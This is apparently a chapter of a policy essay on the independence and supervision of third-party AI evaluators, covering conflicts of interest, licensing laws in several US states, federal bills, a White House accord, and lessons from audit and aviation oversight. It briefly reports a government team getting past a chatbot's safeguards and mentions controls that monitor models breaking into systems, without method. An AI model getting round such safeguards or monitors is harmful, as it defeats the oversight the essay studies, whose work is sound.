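A separate SEC rule bars auditors from having business relationships with the companies they audit. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking new public audit clients for six months because it had audited PeopleSoft, a software company, while also earning money from installing PeopleSoft's products for others. Under an equivalent AI rule, Accenture could evaluate Anthropic or help sell Claude, but not both.

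Accenture's size does help. It has revenue of about $70 billion a year and works with many AI companies, so it could argue that it would lose far more from a scandal than from one unhappy partner. But the managers who run its Anthropic business have their own targets, which an unfavorable report could make them miss. Separating them from Faculty would reduce the pressure without changing the parent company's interest. The rule could allow a consultancy to evaluate developers whose products it does not sell, much as an audit firm can advise companies that another firm audits. If every large consultancy sold every leading model, none would be eligible, and public money would have to support firms that only evaluate. A public body should also decide whether to grant exceptions, because a developer's own directors would have little reason to refuse them.

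### Evaluators and developers as one community

Friendship and shared training are harder to regulate than sales. Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), who found "cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and the employees of frontier developers. They share professional networks and often have similar ideas about which risks matter. Bogen and colleagues fear a "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny. For example, a group worried mainly about catastrophic misuse or loss of control might run rigorous tests but pay too little attention to a hiring tool that discriminates against disabled applicants.

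Evidence that such closeness makes evaluators lenient is weaker. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a small METR team discussed confidential material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The review still found that Anthropic had not given adequate evidence for its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research.

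Anthropic's main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so even a unanimous result could not establish that the chance was very low. Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic went back to them, and METR thought this might have encouraged safer-looking answers, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR accepted the overall conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report that the public model had automated a dangerous field.

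This is good evidence that evaluators can criticise people they know well. It is weaker evidence against the worry about a monoculture, because METR was reviewing an argument about a risk that Anthropic had chosen to examine. METR did broaden the question slightly by pointing out that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it. But a reviewer who shares the developer's main concerns can be an excellent critic of the evidence and still miss a risk that the developer has also missed.

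Kalkar and colleagues want institutions to manage bias, as forensic science does, because good intentions do not prevent it. They recommend testing evaluators' proficiency and building teams with a wider range of knowledge. A team testing accessibility, for example, could include disabled people and specialists who have never worked in AI.

### The cost of strict separation

A ban on hiring anyone who had worked for a developer would have kept Irving and Leung out of UK AISI, depriving it of people who know how companies train models and where internal tests tend to fail. The institute's results suggest that its staff have been useful critics. The New York Times reports that they found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and that Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

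Some of that skill comes from elsewhere. Davies arrived from Harvard, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions hires from leading PhD programmes. The institute can also recruit people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. A testing body could therefore fill many posts without hiring from developers, but it would struggle to find people with experience of running large training projects, because very few have gained it anywhere else.

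A government can treat a past employer as disqualifying without a published rule, as reportedly happened at CAISI. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its head in April 2026 and left within a week. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says that, according to reports at the time, the administration forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after three months, and the administration gave no reason.

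By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent head. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two anonymous former officials who said that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. If the reports about Burns are right, the administration removed an expert because of a dispute with his former employer, while the centre's staff came under closer political control. Had Burns been required in writing to sell any Anthropic shares and stay out of decisions about the company for a year or two, he would have had a rule to cite in his defence when officials wanted him gone.

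A charter can restrict financial ties to developers more strictly than past employment with them. It can ban shares in developers, outside pay and business with the companies under test, since these bans exclude little expertise. Former employees of a developer can join, but should not lead an evaluation of that company for their first two years. They can still explain its systems to the people leading the evaluation. Each team should include at least one person who has never worked for a developer and who has the right to add a test that the others consider unnecessary.

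## Licensing and inspecting private evaluators

A charter can restrict the shares, job moves and side businesses of a public body's own staff, but many AI evaluators work for nonprofits and commercial firms that no charter covers. A government can supervise them through a two-tier system, in which private evaluators test the developers and a public authority licenses the evaluators, inspects samples of their work and withdraws the licences of those that do poor work. The authority needs fewer specialists than it would need to test every model itself, but it still needs enough to recognise a bad evaluation.

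### Regulatory markets

The best-known version of this idea in AI comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They published a first draft in 2019, when Clark worked for OpenAI and Hadfield advised it, and a fuller one in 2023, *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance*. They argue that governments lack the speed and expertise to write technical rules for AI, and that companies regulating themselves do not answer to the public. Their system would work roughly like this:

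1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private organisations apply for licences to act as regulators and show that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. The law requires companies in the industry to buy regulation from a licensed organisation, but each company chooses which one.
4. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods.
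5. The government checks the results and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The third step brings back the problem with credit ratings, because a developer would prefer the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the fifth step to prevent this. It could work for car accidents, which happen often enough for the authority to compare regulators' records. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, so two regulators might both have clean records for five years even if one was careless. The authority would have to judge the quality of the evaluations, which takes much more skill than counting accidents.

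The threat of losing a licence also has to be credible. In the earlier example, an adverse report cost an evaluator an expected $5 million of business from one developer. Suppose losing its licence would cost the same evaluator $50 million, because all its clients would leave. The evaluator would then expect to lose more from a lenient report than from an adverse one only if the lenient report had more than a 10 per cent chance of ending in revocation. If an authority re-examined a fifth of all evaluations, detected half of the lenient ones it re-examined, and revoked the licence every time, the chance would be exactly 10 per cent. If it revoked the licence in only a quarter of the cases it detected, the chance would be 2.5 per cent.

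### What the states have enacted

American states began to build parts of this system in 2026, though none has built all of it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and the company must not control its conclusions. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity.

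SB 813 does not require companies to hire an IVO or the agency to inspect evaluations. Each IVO sends the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but the report need not include its findings. The law would not oblige anyone to act if an IVO concluded that a model was dangerous. The main legal effect is in lawsuits over harm, where the fact that a company was audited is relevant but not conclusive. A company could therefore benefit from an audit even if the result was mediocre, although a plaintiff could presumably use a bad result against it.

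A January draft would have set up a separate AI Standards and Safety Commission (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026), but the final law gives the work to an existing agency whose head the governor appoints.

California's second law creates a compulsory register of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must pay a fee and describe their services and procedures, but they do not have to pass any test of competence. The independence rules are more specific than those in SB 813:

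- An auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It may not audit systems or controls that it designed, built or ran for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit as the company's employee during the previous 12 months.
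- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company until their part in it is over.

Earlier versions of the last rule barred auditors from joining a company they had audited for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them start the next day.

The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint. It can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. Complaints can be valuable, as the KPMG case showed, but a regulator that waits for them depends on an insider noticing the misconduct and being willing to report it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the new independence rules, and the state accountancy board investigates them.

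Even a register costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. At the top of that range, the register would cost as much as all of CAISI did in mid-2025.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, is a pilot. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient evaluator. A company that fails loses little more than this support in court.

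Illinois is the only state that requires developers to be audited. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. These rules would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether they would exclude a consultancy like Accenture, which helps other companies install a developer's products.

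Illinois does not license auditors. The developer chooses its own, and no agency approves the choice beforehand or inspects the work later. The audit is also narrow. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, requires the auditor to report whether the developer complied with the law's rules on safety planning, including the developer's own framework. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak plan, and does not have to test whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

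The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A bad finding carries no automatic penalty, but the attorney general can sue over the underlying violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue, so publication will probably worry large developers more than the fine.

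| Measure | Who licenses evaluators | Who must undergo evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | Same agency, through a register | Nobody |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Mainly CAISI | Developers of frontier models, twice a year |
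| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Department of Commerce | Very large frontier developers, twice a year |

Virginia and Ohio are further behind. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would let the attorney general license them and revoke a licence if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. However, each IVO could choose which risks to assess, so even an independent and competent evaluator could be licensed without ever assessing the most important risk.

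### The federal proposals

The two federal proposals would combine licences for evaluators with duties on developers, which the states have kept separate. Under the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by a Republican and a Democratic member of the House, evaluators licensed mainly by CAISI would audit frontier models for catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department would verify every six months that the largest developers were reducing such risks. CAISI would develop the standards.

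The June draft would also give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. There is a fair argument for this, because a small evaluator could never pay for the damage from an AI catastrophe and might be unable to buy insurance. But investors can sue a company's auditor for carelessness, which gives auditors a reason to do good work even when their regulator is inattentive. Under the draft, victims of a careless evaluation could not sue, so licensing would provide almost the only incentive for evaluators to be careful. A cap on damages would protect small evaluators while preserving some of the incentive that lawsuits provide.

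The draft would also override some state AI laws. By contrast, the Illinois bill, as it stood before final passage, let developers comply with a federal rule instead of the state's if the state agency judged the federal rule at least as strict. That would let Congress set a national standard, but developers would still be audited if that standard turned out to be weak.

### The White House Accord

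While Congress considered these proposals, the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on a voluntary alternative. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, it has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into systems it should not enter.
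2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The design resembles corporate auditing, where a committee of directors oversees both internal and external auditors, but it lacks a second tier. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the agreement names no auditor, no supervising agency, no penalties and no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Each company picks its own auditor, and none of the four layers requires it to publish the auditor's report.

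On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on time could therefore start work before the standards it was meant to check were in place. The deadline for the board committees is softer, since each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

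The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. This could make their audits more comparable, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that it may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A public authority that set the standards itself would avoid most of that risk and keep the companies from writing the standards for their own audits.

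The Accord's advantage is speed. It should put auditors inside six companies, including most of the leading American developers, a year before the Illinois duty begins. If the auditors publish critical reports, the arrangement will have worked better than its terms suggest. But a company can replace an auditor it dislikes, and no one outside the company is responsible for asking why.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

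The private firms that audit American companies have had an outside supervisor for more than twenty years, which provides a long record of how such supervision works. Before 2002 the profession supervised itself, and the large firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report in the last of these reviews of Andersen, released about a month after Enron went bankrupt. Congress then made the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) responsible for supervising auditors.

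The board annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects others at least every three years. Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the firm's working papers, question the audit team and give the firm a chance to respond. The board then publishes a report that names the firm but not its clients. In the most serious category of deficiency, the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

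According to the board's staff, 34 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2021 had at least one such deficiency. The rate rose to 40 per cent in 2022 and 46 per cent in 2023, then fell to 39 per cent in 2024. The four largest firms did better, at 26 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024.

These numbers are alarming, but inspectors look for difficult audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficiency means that the auditor had not done enough to know whether the company's accounts were right, not that they were wrong. The rise up to 2023 may reflect stricter inspectors or a different mix of firms as well as worse auditing. Still, without inspections, investors would have had no way to tell the well-supported audit opinions from the others.

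Foreign auditors provide better evidence that inspection changes behaviour. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors of companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial because countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with the trial's.

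China was the most important country to refuse. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the refusal continued, and the board gained full access in 2022. At the first two firms it reported on, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed. That sample is tiny, and it is more instructive that the threat of removal got the board access after years of negotiation had failed.

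Punishment has been the weaker part of the system. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously defective audits by the four largest firms that the board's inspectors had reported since it began work. The board had brought only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff. It also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages repairs, but clients may not hear about a problem while it lasts.

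Removing one of the four large audit firms left after Andersen's collapse in 2002 would be harder still, because many large companies would struggle to find a new auditor among the other three. The problem would arise sooner in AI, where an authority that licensed three teams to test for biological weapons would find it hard to ban one. Suspending individual evaluators, or barring a firm from new clients for six months, would be a more believable threat.

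### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has for decades let private engineers do some of its checking. From 2009, a unit of Boeing employees checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected and managed the unit's members, whereas the FAA had appointed many of their predecessors individually. An FAA office with about 45 staff oversaw the unit, which had about 1,500 members.

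The FAA delegated more certification work to Boeing as the company developed the 737 MAX. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and FAA engineers did not fully understand the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

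A House committee's investigation, published by its Democratic majority in 2020, found conflicts inside the delegated unit. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the members who responded said they had encountered undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The pressure also reached the FAA, which supervised the unit. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

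A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged in January 2020 that the FAA's system of delegating certification work was sound overall, though it recommended improvements. The FAA could not certify every part of every aircraft itself without far more staff, and flying had become much safer during the decades when it delegated work. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Federal engineers might have missed the danger too if the company had hidden it from them.

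Even so, a well-staffed supervisor would have had a better chance of asking the right question. Congress seems to have agreed, and in December 2020 it passed a law that requires the FAA to approve individual members of such units and forbids companies to interfere with their work.

### Why one record is better

The PCAOB's record is better than the FAA's, though far from good. The comparison is a little unfair to the FAA, because everyone sees a plane crash, while a careless audit of healthy accounts may never come to light. Several differences in design probably also contributed to the gap.

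The most important difference is who employs the people doing the checking. Audit firms depend on their clients for fees, but an auditor's salary, promotion and daily instructions come from the firm, which has other clients. Boeing employed the members of its own unit, so anyone there who delayed the 737 MAX was delaying their employer's most important product. IVOs would resemble audit firms in this respect. Embedded evaluators would too, even though they sit in the developer's offices, as long as the developer has no say over their careers.

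PCAOB inspectors also review completed audits. This lets them check whether the evidence supports the auditor's conclusion, which they could not do by looking only at the firm's procedures. An inspector of AI evaluators would rerun some of the recorded tests and read the logs from others. The board names the firms it criticises, so clients and journalists can ask those firms further questions.

A regulator also needs enough staff to supervise the people it delegates to. The FAA had one supervisor for every 33 people acting on its behalf, too few to look closely at much of what it had delegated. Regulators should not delegate some risks at all. The FAA could have kept control of any software able to override a pilot, and an AI authority could likewise use its own staff to test for the most dangerous abilities.

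None of the three state laws that license or register evaluators requires routine inspection of finished work, and Illinois has no supervisor of evaluators at all. The oversight these laws provide is weaker in this respect than the PCAOB's. In one way it is weaker even than the FAA's arrangement with Boeing, because the FAA at least had an office assigned to oversee that arrangement. California could add inspections when it writes its procedures, because SB 813 lets the agency decide how to judge whether an IVO has met appropriate standards.

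### Who wants licensing

Developers mostly prefer national rules. MLex (2026) reports that major AI companies and Newsom were urging Congress to set them while California adopted its own. One standard would be cheaper to follow than several but might also be weaker. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic offered Congress would allow the government to act only when an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Developers have also welcomed the voluntary Accord. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

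Audit firms want to sell these assessments and would like rules that favour qualified sellers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of assessors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules, but her description of the gap could still be accurate. She also warns that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers.

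In California, support came from groups that want outside checks on the industry. Omidyar Network (2026), which makes grants and investments, backed both bills. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared registered AI auditors to financial auditors and called AB 1405 a good first step. SB 813 came from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs. A Fathom survey found that 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of the idea, but few respondents can have dealt with an IVO, so the result mostly measures how the description sounded.

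The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as premature. Its witness argued that AI auditing had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would encourage poor audits and create distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its argument is good, because a state register can make a weak auditor look official even if the website carries a disclaimer. The law partly addresses this problem by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards where they exist, but many AI risks have no such standards.

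Licensing should start with work that evaluators can already do consistently. An authority could first license them to check whether a developer followed its own security procedures, and wait to license tests for deception until independent teams can reproduce one another's results. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify under the Illinois rules anyway, since financial auditors lack AI expertise and many AI researchers have never run a formal audit.

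Kalkar and colleagues make a different criticism of the laws, that most of the measures concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect everyday uses of AI. Their own organisations would benefit from a wider market. But a licensing authority that learned to judge only one kind of evaluation would find it hard to supervise others, so it should probably hire a broader staff than its first task requires.

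### Whether capture moves up to the licensor

Licensing moves part of the problem of capture up to the licensing authority. A captured authority could license lenient evaluators, refuse strict ones and ignore bad work, and each decision would affect many evaluations at once. Licensed evaluators would also become an industry with its own interests, and they might lobby for requirements that keep out new competitors, as Stigler would predict. Under California's separate route for accountants, an established profession already keeps its own supervisor.

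Developers can also influence the authority. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups on standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs the engineers' knowledge. It may also consult consumer, labour and civil society groups, but the law does not guarantee them a seat. The working groups could therefore easily settle on tests that every large developer already passes.

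The greater danger at the federal level is political. Both proposals rely on the Commerce Department, where CAISI lost two heads within months and former officials have described informal reporting to the White House. According to Crowell & Moring, four officials lead the administration's AI task force. One is Jay Clayton, who replaced all five PCAOB members in 2017 when he was SEC chair. He used lawful powers, and nothing suggests that he has interfered with an AI auditor. But a president who controlled the licensor would not need to influence any evaluator directly, because evaluators would know who renewed their licences.

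This is a drawback, because an evaluator such as METR needs no government licence today and can publish criticism of an administration without risking the loss of one. Legislators can limit the problem by requiring licences only for evaluations that the law makes compulsory. AB 1405 does roughly this, since it covers only audits of compliance with state law. Unlicensed evaluators could then publish results that contradict a licensed evaluator's, which would give outsiders some way to notice if the authority's standards had slipped.

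Without licensing, developers choose their own evaluators and no one checks the result, so a developer has to win over only an evaluator that depends on it. Under licensing, it must also win over a public authority, which can be required to publish its criteria, inspection results and reasons for granting or withdrawing each licence. Licensing is therefore worth having if the authority inspects evaluators, but it can be worse than no licensing if the authority only hands out certificates, because customers will trust them.

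Someone outside the executive needs to check the authority's work. Congress could have the Government Accountability Office hire specialists to repeat a small random sample of the authority's inspections every year and report how often it had missed a serious fault. The auditors would also examine the authority's decisions to refuse or withdraw licences, since a government that wanted to silence a strict evaluator would probably do it through those decisions.
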